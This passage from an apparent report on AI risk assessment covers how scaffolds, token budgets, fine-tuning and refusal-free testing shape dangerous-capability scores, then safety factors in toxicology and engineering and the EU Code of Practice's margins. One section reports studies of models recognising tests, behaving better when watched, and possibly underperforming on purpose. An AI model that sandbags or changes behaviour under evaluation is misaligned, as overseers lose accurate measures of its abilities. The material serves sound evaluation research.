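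With the standard harness, the last two increases in the reasoning setting raised the score by 4.5 and then 3.4 points. Another harness would have added 36 points, but a tester could have concluded from the shrinking gains that the model was approaching its limit.

OpenAI had met the same problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the model having solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. OpenAI had reason to investigate a result that made its model look bad, but a developer has less reason to question a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because that score makes the model easier to release.

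The choice of scaffold, the program that manages an agent's tools and memory, also matters in hacking tests. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 33 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The differences widened on the harder challenges, and one scaffold solved none in the two hardest tiers. A fifth scaffold, added to check the comparison, solved ten challenges, including one that the other four had all failed. Each scaffold was tested only once on each challenge, so the fifth scaffold's success on that one could have been luck.

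Extra help does not always raise the score. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gave a hacking agent written procedures and found no significant improvement across 180 runs. This is weak evidence that the agent was already at its best, because the experiment used only 15 challenges and the agent passed 77.8% of trials without the procedures, which left little room to improve.

### Further training

Developers can also improve a finished model with a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements with those from better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Because the original studies used different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a common unit:

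compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the original model, and C′ is the computing power a larger training run would need to reach the improved performance without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the computing power.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power, so the fine-tuning improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

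Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so improving a leading model was affordable for many people who could never pay to train one. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often specific to one kind of task, whereas a larger training run tends to improve a model more generally.

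These figures are also a poor guide to the gap in a current evaluation. Developers now build several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their models, so a competent tester already gets much of the benefit. Davidson and colleagues left open whether the gains would grow with model size. Measurements from 2026 suggest an answer for one technique, letting the model work for longer.

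### More computing time per task

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that a model can process during a task. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested the effect of raising this cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

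A steady gain of this kind can bring a model past a threshold. Suppose a model solves 12% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 3 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. It would reach a 20% threshold at about 16 million tokens. An attacker could easily afford that, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) then extended the work to more models and other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. All ten models they tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the results don't set an upper limit on performance even for this one way of running the models.

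AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more.

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI estimates that they need millions for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for a week's work. A low token cap therefore excludes the longest tasks first, whatever the model's ability. One test is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to carry out, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

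AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some measurements because it makes models easier to compare. The cap is reasonable for ranking models, but it can mislead a developer who needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also distort the trend in time horizons. Among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI estimated them at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A developer therefore cannot assume that the elicitation gap measured on an old model will be the same for a new one.

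The gain varied widely between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at commonly used budgets with scores at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
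| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the larger budget was less than twice the usual one. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold, but the score barely changed. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A person planning laboratory work may wait days to learn whether a step has succeeded, so the hacking figures cannot be applied directly to biological weapons.

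Feedback can also make a test too generous. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct and let them try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. A hacker often learns from the target whether an attack has worked, but someone asking how to grow a pathogen has nobody to check the answers. The higher score still shows what the model can produce with feedback, but it may overstate how useful the model would be to someone who can't provide any.

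If a model's score stops rising as the budget grows, that is some evidence that the budget was large enough. In AISI's first evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a later version on the simulated network attack, and its score levelled off within the same limit. But a model can seem to be near the limit of its ability with one set-up and do much better with another, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

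### Improvements found after release

Even if evaluators use every known technique, someone may find a better one later. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Barnett and Thiergart report that a new scaffold from the Naptime project raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model had not changed, so a developer that relied on the first result would have underestimated a model already in use.

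This is an extreme case, and the tests involved only one type of flaw. But Barnett and Thiergart add that scores on other benchmarks often improve steadily as people find better ways to use the same model. The developer can then test the model again and add safeguards, unless other people already have the weights.

Davidson and colleagues suggest using a safety buffer to allow for later improvements. Its size is hard to set because measured gains range from almost nothing to more than tenfold, depending on the model, the task and the original set-up.

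### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to look for signs of this in models' written reasoning. Their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compares early and late versions of a model from one experimental training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The share of responses in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

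The tenfold rise comes from a single run, and rates in finished models were lower, at 2.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 0.9% for o4-mini. These figures may understate how often models recognise a test, since a model might recognise one without mentioning it. OpenAI later found that reasoning about the test situation also increased during capabilities training in models newer than o3.

In further experiments with o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reasoning about being evaluated made the model less likely to break rules secretly. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better behaved than it would be elsewhere. The experiments measured behaviour rather than ability, so they can't be used to estimate how much recognition might lower a dangerous-capability score. In principle, a model could recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately do badly on it, and its score would then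 understate its ability.

### Giving evaluators an advantage

Evaluators can reduce the elicitation gap by testing with better access to the model than later users will have. One way is to test a version without refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. If a model could solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of that 20%, it will score 10%. An attacker who gets around the refusals could still reach 20%.

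In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work. Developers may need to create a version without safeguards specially for testing, because they often train a model to be capable and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time.

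Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published results for a model both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly tested the version with safeguards. They also found cases where users had better access than the evaluators. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, but customers could easily remove those safeguards by fine-tuning the model on any data they liked. In another case, Meta described tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

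Fine-tuning gives evaluators a further advantage, because they can train the model on the dangerous task. They also need enough tools and computing time to match a serious attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that evaluators should extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those available to the attackers the developer is worried about. The assessment credits the developer for this rule but asks for more detail on those resources. Without that detail, an outsider cannot check whether the evaluators had the advantage.

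With a large enough advantage, evaluators can turn their lower bound into a credible upper bound on misuse. They need to show that

best result attackers can get ≤ best result evaluators got < threshold

The first inequality depends on the evaluators' advantage. The second comes from the test, with an allowance for sampling error. Even if both hold, an undiscovered method might elicit more capability from the model, but the likely attackers would not be able to use it.

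This is most convincing when the model runs on the developer's servers, the likely attackers are amateurs, and the evaluators have tested a version fine-tuned not to refuse, with a generous budget. Attackers then have less access, skill and computing time than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that even states may have little reason to spend heavily on drawing out the abilities of a model that is no better than their own specialists. They would have more reason if the model offered new abilities or could automate attacks on a large scale.

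The first inequality fails if attackers obtain the weights. Even if the weights remain secure, it can fail gradually as computing becomes cheaper and people publish better scaffolds. A large number of users can also find abilities that evaluators miss, because together they try more prompts. Suppose that one in 10,000 new ways of prompting a model would unlock a dangerous ability. Evaluators who try 500 have about a 5% chance of finding one, while users who together try 50,000 have a 99% chance, and whoever finds one can tell the others.

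Fine-tuning is also less useful for unfamiliar dangers. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no training examples exist for a type of flaw that humans have never discovered. An upper bound based on fine-tuning therefore applies mainly to attacks that experts already understand.

The argument compares evaluators with human attackers, so it does not work for the risk that an AI system will cause harm on its own. Such a system might use abilities that no human had drawn out. Evaluators would need to find everything the system could do, and Barnett and Thiergart think that no current method can show they have found everything.

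## How do fixed uncertainty factors work in toxicology and engineering?

Toxicologists and structural engineers regularly have to make decisions that their tests cannot fully support, and they use fixed factors to allow for what they don't know. A toxicologist may have only a rat study when deciding how much of a pesticide people can safely eat, and an engineer has to approve a bridge without knowing the heaviest load it will ever carry. Defenders of existing regulation point to these factors when precautionary critics accuse regulators of ignoring uncertainty, so it matters what the factors cover and how well they have worked.

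### From a rat study to a human dose

In a typical toxicity study, researchers give groups of animals different daily doses of a substance and compare them with a group that gets none. The highest dose at which they find no harmful effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Dividing the NOAEL by uncertainty factors gives the reference dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the reference dose as an estimate, uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, of how much people can take in every day of their lives without appreciable risk.

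reference dose = NOAEL / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, a philosophical analysis of such factors, give the usual values:

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| U_A | People may be more sensitive than the test animals | 10 |
| U_H | Some people are more sensitive than others | 10, sometimes as low as 1 |
| U_S | The study was short, but people may be exposed for life | Below 10 |
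| U_D | Some kinds of study are missing | 1 to 100 |
| M | Anything else that experts consider relevant | Below 10 |

Suppose the NOAEL in a long rat study is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 10 × 10 gives a reference dose of 0.5 mg/kg a day, or 35 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg. If the study had been too short to show the effects of lifelong exposure, a further factor of 3 would lower the reference dose to about 0.17 mg/kg a day.

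The total factor can be much larger than 100. For a single exposure to the insecticide chlorpyrifos, the EPA used a study in which even the lowest dose given to rats, 1.5 mg/kg, inhibited an enzyme in their blood. The study therefore had no NOAEL, and the agency divided by 3 to estimate one. It then divided by the usual 100, and by another 10 to protect infants, children and breastfeeding women. The result was 0.0005 mg/kg, 3,000 times lower than the lowest rat dose. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) notes that since 1996, US law has called for an extra tenfold margin for infants and children in pesticide limits.

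### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing by 100. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the later history of the number and describes the original choice as arbitrary. In 1957, an international committee on food additives accepted it "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee expected the factor to cover differences between species, the small number of test animals compared with the human population, and illnesses that make some people more vulnerable. It also expected the factor to allow for errors in estimating how much people eat, and for additives that do more harm together than separately.

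Toxicologists only later explained the factor of 100 as 10 × 10, with one ten for the difference between animals and people and the other for differences among people. By the early 1980s, they had stopped relying on the factor to cover combinations of chemicals. Experts on pesticide residues decided in 1981 that combinations required no change to the method, partly because the possible interactions were unlimited and there was very little data on them. Neither reason shows that the effect of combinations is small. If someone takes in a hundred substances, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 1%.

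In the early 1990s, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each ten again. He separated toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, changes and gets rid of a substance, from toxicodynamics, which is how the body responds to the amount that reaches its tissues. The World Health Organization published a modified version in 1994:

| | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
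| Animals to people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Person to person | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Renwick had data on only a few medicines and sweeteners, and those data would have supported a factor of 10 just for toxicokinetic differences between species. He chose values that kept the total factor at 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

The division is still useful because regulators with good data on one part can replace that number and keep the rest. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the practice of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of substances that accumulate in the body. If regulators base the assessment on the amount inside the body instead of the amount eaten, they no longer need the toxicokinetic factor of 4, and the factor for differences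 between species falls from 10 to 2.5.

### What later data showed about the factors

Much of the difference between species comes from body size. Small animals clear many chemicals faster for their weight, so the same dose per kilogram usually affects them less. A common rule assumes that this clearance rises with body weight to the power of three quarters, which gives a correction of

(human weight / animal weight)^(1/4)

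For a 70 kg person and a 250 g rat, the correction for body size is 280^(1/4), or about 4. For a mouse it is about 7. A factor of 10 therefore covers people being up to 2.5 times as sensitive as a rat after the size correction, but only 1.4 times as sensitive as a mouse.

The remaining differences can be much larger than that. For 61 cancer drugs, researchers compared the dose that killed 10% of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The animal dose was more than ten times the human dose for 37% of the drugs in mice, 19% in rats and 3% in dogs. The patients were seriously ill and doctors normally inject such drugs, so these percentages may not apply to chemicals in food. But a factor of 10 still seems too small for many substances.

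The factor of ten for differences among people has a similar record. Martin and colleagues report an estimate by Renwick and a co-author that it fails to cover about 160 adults in a million, well above the 1 to 10 in a million that toxicologists often treat as acceptable. Newborn babies are at greater risk. In data on 44 drugs, about a quarter of full-term babies in their first week and 70% of premature ones took more than 3.16 times as long as the average adult to clear half the drug. No child older than two months exceeded that limit. To protect 99% of people who inherit a slow form of one liver enzyme, the toxicokinetic part of the factor would have to be 52 for substances that the body clears mainly through that enzyme.

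Newer data support a smaller factor for short studies. Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2 for going from a study of about 90 days to lifelong exposure, which would raise the reference dose in the earlier example from 0.17 to 0.25 mg/kg. They cite an analysis of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticide ingredients, which found similar NOAELs whether the studies lasted two weeks or two years.

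Part of the difference earlier researchers saw between short and long studies came from how they gave the dose. Researchers often mix a chemical into the feed at a constant concentration, and rats eat less relative to their body weight as they grow. In male rats, the average daily dose is therefore about 1.7 times lower in a long study than in a 90-day one, so the long study can have a lower NOAEL simply because the rats received less of the chemical for their weight. EFSA does not apply the factor of 2 to substances that accumulate in the body, since a short study could miss most of their effect.

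### Why a small study can permit a higher dose

A NOAEL depends on how many animals the researchers used. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of ten will contain no harmed animals about 35% of the time, and a group of fifty about 0.5% of the time. Even if one or two animals in the small group fall ill, the result may not be statistically significant. A smaller study therefore tends to produce a higher NOAEL and so a higher reference dose, which rewards a manufacturer for collecting less evidence.

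The risk at the NOAEL can be considerable. *A Signal-to-Noise Crossover Dose as the Point of Departure* examined two-year cancer studies in animals and found a median risk at the NOAEL of close to 10%. Martin and colleagues cite cases where the risk was as high as 25%.

A small sample was also central to a dispute over perchlorate, a drinking-water contaminant that reduces the uptake of iodide, which the thyroid needs. In 2005, the EPA accepted a reference dose based on a 14-day study of 37 healthy adults. Volunteers on the lowest dose, 0.007 mg/kg a day, had no statistically significant reduction in uptake, and dividing that dose by 10 to allow for differences among people gave the reference dose of 0.0007 mg/kg a day. But only seven people had received the lowest dose, and four of them took up less iodide. Massachusetts later used a factor of 100, which made its reference dose ten times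 lower.

Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose to avoid this problem. They fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and find the dose that causes a chosen increase in harm, often 10%. They then divide the lower confidence limit of that dose, known as the BMDL, by the uncertainty factors. Suppose the benchmark dose estimate is 60 mg/kg in two studies, but the lower limit is 50 in the large study and 20 in the small one. Dividing by 100 gives reference doses of 0.5 and 0.2 mg/kg, so the smaller study now leads to the stricter limit. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reaffirms EFSA's view that this method is more advanced than using a NOAEL.

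A BMDL allows for sampling error directly, so the uncertainty factors cover other problems, such as the differences between rats and people. It does not account for effects that the researchers never looked for.

### When better knowledge calls for a larger factor

Clausen and Cantwell point out that an uncertainty factor should increase if new information shows that people are much more sensitive than the test animals. Toxicologists often assume that they can use a smaller factor once they know more.

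The total factor can change greatly when the default toxicokinetic factor of 4 is replaced with a measured ratio of how fast animals and people clear a drug from their blood. Mice clear the antibiotic cefotetan about 35 times as fast as people do, so using 35 instead of 4 would raise the total for a mouse study from 100 to 875. Dogs clear another compound at only about a quarter of the human rate, and using that ratio would reduce the total for a dog study to about 6.5.

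Martin and colleagues want default factors to represent a reasonable worst case, so that manufacturers have a reason to collect data that might justify smaller ones. They don't think the present defaults are large enough to do this. A manufacturer that suspects people are unusually sensitive to its product is better off accepting the default than paying for research that would raise it.

### Carcinogens without a safe dose

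A reference dose makes sense only if a low enough dose does no harm. Regulators generally do not assume this for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because even a small amount might damage a cell and lead to a tumour. Dividing the result of an animal study by 100 or 1,000 would give a lower dose, but regulators could not call that dose safe.

European regulators used to advise keeping exposure to such substances as low as reasonably achievable. EFSA's *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* explains that this gave officials no basis for deciding which substance to tackle first. In 2005, EFSA proposed comparing the substances by a ratio:

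margin of exposure = reference point / human exposure

The reference point is usually the BMDL for a 10% increase in tumours. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. This figure is the product of the usual factor of 100, a factor of 10 for differences between people in how well their cells repair DNA and control growth, and another factor of 10 because the reference point is not a dose without effect.

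Ethyl carbamate, a carcinogen found in some foods and alcoholic drinks, has a reference point of 0.3 mg per kg of body weight a day, or 18 mg a day for a 60 kg person. *Ethyl carbamate in Swedish and American smokeless tobacco products* cites an estimate that people take in at most about 1 microgram a day from food, not counting alcoholic drinks. The margin, which is the reference point divided by the intake, is therefore at least about 18,000, so food alone is a low priority for action. At 1.8 micrograms a day, the margin would fall to 10,000.

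The margin ranks substances without estimating how many people will develop cancer. If the risk fell in a straight line from 10% at the reference point to zero at a dose of zero, a margin of 10,000 would mean a risk of about 1 in 100,000. But animal studies are too small to show whether the line is straight at such low doses, and different curves that fit the same data can give risk estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. The European Chemicals Agency nevertheless offers a straight-line calculation as one of its methods. *Genotoxicity assessment* describes its aim as finding an exposure that corresponds to "a low, possibly theoretical, risk".

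### Partial factors in engineering

Builders have probably always added extra strength for safety, but *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates numerical safety factors to the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. With a factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect.

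Many modern building codes use separate factors for the load and for the structure's resistance, meaning the load it can withstand. The basic rule is

load × γS ≤ resistance / γR

where both factors are at least 1. Suppose a beam has to carry 100 kN, about the weight of ten tonnes, and the factors are 1.5 for load and 1.15 for resistance. The engineer treats the load as 150 kN. The resistance must still be at least 150 kN after division by 1.15, so the beam needs a resistance of 172.5 kN.

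The load and strength used in the rule are already cautious estimates. Engineers commonly use a load with only a 5% chance of being exceeded and a strength that 95% of such beams would exceed. If beam strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of the average, the average beam must carry about 206 kN for 95% of beams to reach 172.5 kN.

An engineer can build each factor from several parts. One part may allow for errors in measurement or theory, and another may depend on how many people will be in or near the building. Because the second part reflects the consequences of a collapse, a theatre can have a larger factor than a barn even if the engineer is equally sure of both calculations.

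### The five sources of failure

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are supposed to cover. In the terms used for AI evaluations, they fall into these groups:

| Source of failure | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Higher loads than expected | Largely statistical |
| Weaker materials than expected | Largely statistical |
| An imperfect theory of how the structure fails | Non-statistical: model uncertainty |
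| Unknown ways of failing | Non-statistical: fundamental uncertainty |
| Human error, for example in the design | Non-statistical: model uncertainty |

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary and describe the variation with a probability distribution. They have much less data on the distribution's extremes, or tails, which matter most because a structure usually fails under an exceptional load or at an exceptionally weak point.

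Suppose tests of a type of beam show an average strength of 100 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN. Two common curves, the gamma and lognormal distributions, can both have this average and standard deviation. They give almost the same chance of a beam weaker than 80 kN, 16% and 15%. But the chance of a beam weaker than 40 kN is about 1 in 21,000 with the gamma curve and 1 in 340,000 with the lognormal one. A few hundred tests would almost certainly include no beam that weak, so engineers could not tell directly from them which figure was right. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 tests without such a beam to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1 in 100,000.

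Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers use fixed factors even for problems they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities. For the other three sources, he argues that it is hard to correct a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. The formula from Ord and colleagues makes such a correction, but someone has to supply the probability of a mistake and the risk if there is one.

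A safety factor can help without either number. If a chemical reaction that the engineer did not foresee or assign a probability to weakens the 172.5 kN beam by 30%, the beam can still carry about 121 kN, more than the expected 100 kN. But the extra strength would not help if a flood washed away the ground under the foundations. A safety factor therefore covers unknown ways of failing only when they increase the load or reduce the strength, and only up to the size of the factor.

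Engineers partly make up for this by using several independent barriers. Sweden plans to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock, so that if a canister fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay and rock may still contain the waste. The *Titanic*'s hull was divided into sixteen compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

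Hansson would keep lifeboats, like the sprinklers in his earlier example, even if engineers calculated that the ship was so safe that the boats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. If the true chance of sinking were a hundred times the calculated one, the cost per life would fall to ten million dollars. Spending the same money elsewhere might still save more lives, and Hansson does not say how expensive a precaution would have to be before an engineer should leave it out.

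### A rule for being safe enough

Clausen and Cantwell compare safety factors to the advice that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. This rule combines evidence about how quickly people react and how well brakes work with a value judgment that avoiding a crash is worth a slightly longer journey. Drivers can follow it without estimating the chance of a crash or weighing that chance against arriving sooner.

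They describe such rules as decision methods, which are procedures for reaching a decision, as distinct from criteria of rightness, which are standards for what makes a decision correct. Someone can believe that the right action is the one with the highest expected value and still recommend the three-second rule, because a driver calculating expected values would pay less attention to the road. Toxicologists have a further reason to rely on a rule, since they cannot ethically give people increasing doses of a poison to measure the risk.

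A reference dose depends on value judgments, which are easy to overlook because the dose is calculated by dividing a laboratory result by uncertainty factors. The dose is supposed to be "unlikely" to put people at "appreciable" risk. Clausen and Cantwell ask whether "unlikely" means a probability of one half, one in a thousand or one in a million. An animal study cannot answer that question. US laws on air and water also leave it open by requiring an "adequate" or "ample" margin of safety. The Institute of Medicine reports that a federal appeals court upheld an EPA air-quality standard in 1980 on the ground that Congress had meant the agency to use its judgement under uncertainty.

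Some toxicologists want to separate factors that estimate a scientific quantity, such as the difference between rats and people, from factors that add protection for policy reasons. Clausen and Cantwell doubt that regulators can keep the two apart. Officials use the same rule when they decide which study to order and when they interpret its results, and they often multiply all the factors into one number. Publishing the factors separately would still help, because a scientist could then dispute the estimate without appearing to dispute the policy.

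Clausen and Cantwell also interpret safety factors as a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Philosophers have objected that it makes no sense to choose an option while knowing that another is better overall. Clausen and Cantwell take this objection seriously, but consider satisficing more useful when the standard applies to safety alone. Once a drug is safe enough, its developers can stop looking for a safer version and work on making it cheaper. But the rule gives them no reason to make the drug safer still, even if they could halve the remaining risk at almost no cost.

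The dose rule also assumes monotonicity, meaning that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. Without this assumption, a study that found no harm at 50 mg/kg would provide no assurance about 0.5 mg/kg. The assumption is usually reasonable, but More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, confirm exceptions in some studies, particularly where a substance acts on the body's receptors, as hormones do. If a substance disrupted hormones at 0.5 mg/kg but had no visible effect at 50 mg/kg, regulators who divided the higher dose by 100 would set the limit at a harmful dose. A larger factor might not avoid the problem, but testing lower doses could reveal it.

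Even when the assumption holds, a fixed factor can lead to a firmer conclusion than the data support. In a fictional example from Clausen and Cantwell, a rat study gives a NOAEL of 4 mg/kg for blindness. Given the uncertainty in the study and in how sensitive people are compared with rats, the highest safe human dose is between about 0.15 and 33 mg/kg, at 90% confidence. Dividing the NOAEL by 10 for species gives 0.4 mg/kg, and any lower dose counts as safe under the rule, even though the data don't rule out blindness at 0.3 mg/kg.

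### How often have the factors protected people?

Critics can point out that the factor of 100 began as an arbitrary choice and that Renwick later fitted its parts to the total. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* warns that a factor applied inflexibly can be too large for one substance and too small for another.

Factors also protect poorly against effects that nobody tested for. Studies of adult animals cannot predict the damage a chemical might do during critical stages of a child's development. Regulators can add a factor for the missing study, but it has to be large enough. In the earlier example, a NOAEL of 50 mg/kg and a total factor of 300 gave a reference dose of 0.17 mg/kg. If the chemical harmed unborn children at 0.1 mg/kg, doses between 0.1 and 0.17 mg/kg would be below the reference dose but could still harm them.

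Defenders answer that a fixed factor is simple and needs no further data on the chemical, so officials can use it when they cannot wait for more research. Clausen and Cantwell add that some factors have changed in response to events and new findings. An old factor may therefore be sound even if nobody remembers all the reasons for it. They admit they do not know how much new evidence should overrule it.

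A rough factor is also good enough when people are exposed to far less than the limit. If they take in 0.001 mg/kg a day, it makes no practical difference whether the correct limit is 0.5 or 0.05. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* makes the similar point that the traditional method suits decisions where exposure is well below the limit. The method is much less suitable when exposure is close to the limit and a small change in the factor would reverse the decision.

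The standard factor of 100 appears to be larger than necessary for most chemicals but too small for a substantial minority. Using data on cancer drugs and on differences among mostly healthy adults, Martin and colleagues calculated that a rat study would need a factor of more than 100 for 15 to 20% of chemicals. In that calculation, a factor of about 15 would be enough for the typical chemical, but covering 95% of chemicals would take about 330. Estimates by other methods put the share that needs more than 100 between under 5% and nearly 40%. Without more data, regulators cannot tell whether 100 is enough for a new chemical.

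*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* reports an analysis by Chiu and colleagues (2018) that estimated the risk remaining at existing reference doses. They replaced each fixed factor with a range of possible values and calculated more than 1,500 reference doses for over 600 chemicals. Most existing reference doses carried a risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. For some, the risk was below 1 in 10,000, and in the most extreme case it could be as high as 62%.

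These figures are upper limits, so the actual risk is probably lower, and they apply to people who take in the full reference dose. Some of the effects are also much less serious than others. Even so, the figures are far above the 1 in 100,000 or lower that many people would expect from a dose described as having no appreciable risk. Their wide range also shows that the same procedure protects people much better from some chemicals than from others.

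For this reason, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a 2023 consensus statement, recommends replacing reference doses with doses tied to a stated level of risk. The two methods can agree fairly closely. For the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* derives a dose of 0.001 mg/kg a day with fixed factors and 0.0005 mg/kg a day with the probabilistic method, which had a target of no more than 1% of people affected. This is only one chemical, and the probabilistic result depends on the ranges the researchers chose. But the probabilistic method states its target risk, so others can argue about whether 1% is acceptable.

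EFSA has kept the factor of 100 for now. Bennekou and colleagues say uncertainty factors tend to be conservative, but recommend an international review of the scientific basis for the factor of 100. EFSA does not want to change it alone because regulators use it worldwide.

Hansson gives no figures on how often structures fail despite their safety factors, so his defence of them is an argument about uncertainty rather than a record of success. Engineers can learn more easily than toxicologists whether a factor is large enough. When a bridge collapses, they can investigate the cause and change the rules. If a chemical makes one person in a thousand ill at its reference dose, and the illness has many other causes, doctors may never connect the two, and regulators could go on for decades using a factor that is too small.

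## What margins do AI developers and regulators use?

Developers of advanced AI and their regulators have no equivalent of the toxicologist's factor of 100. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. Anthropic adopted a numerical margin in 2023 and dropped it a year later. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have also treated models as having reached a capability threshold when they could not show that the models were below it.

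### The European safety margin

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and they can use other means instead. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, whose harms could spread widely through society.

Under Measure 4.1, a company normally divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it has to build a safety margin into that decision. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three things:

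- the source of the risk may change, for example because people find ways to improve the model after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards may fail, for example because users get around them or switch them off

Most of these examples are forms of model uncertainty. They do not include sampling error, although a company would have to count it among the uncertainties of its assessment. The record of past assessments could also reflect some fundamental uncertainty, because an earlier assessment that missed a danger nobody had listed would count as a failure.

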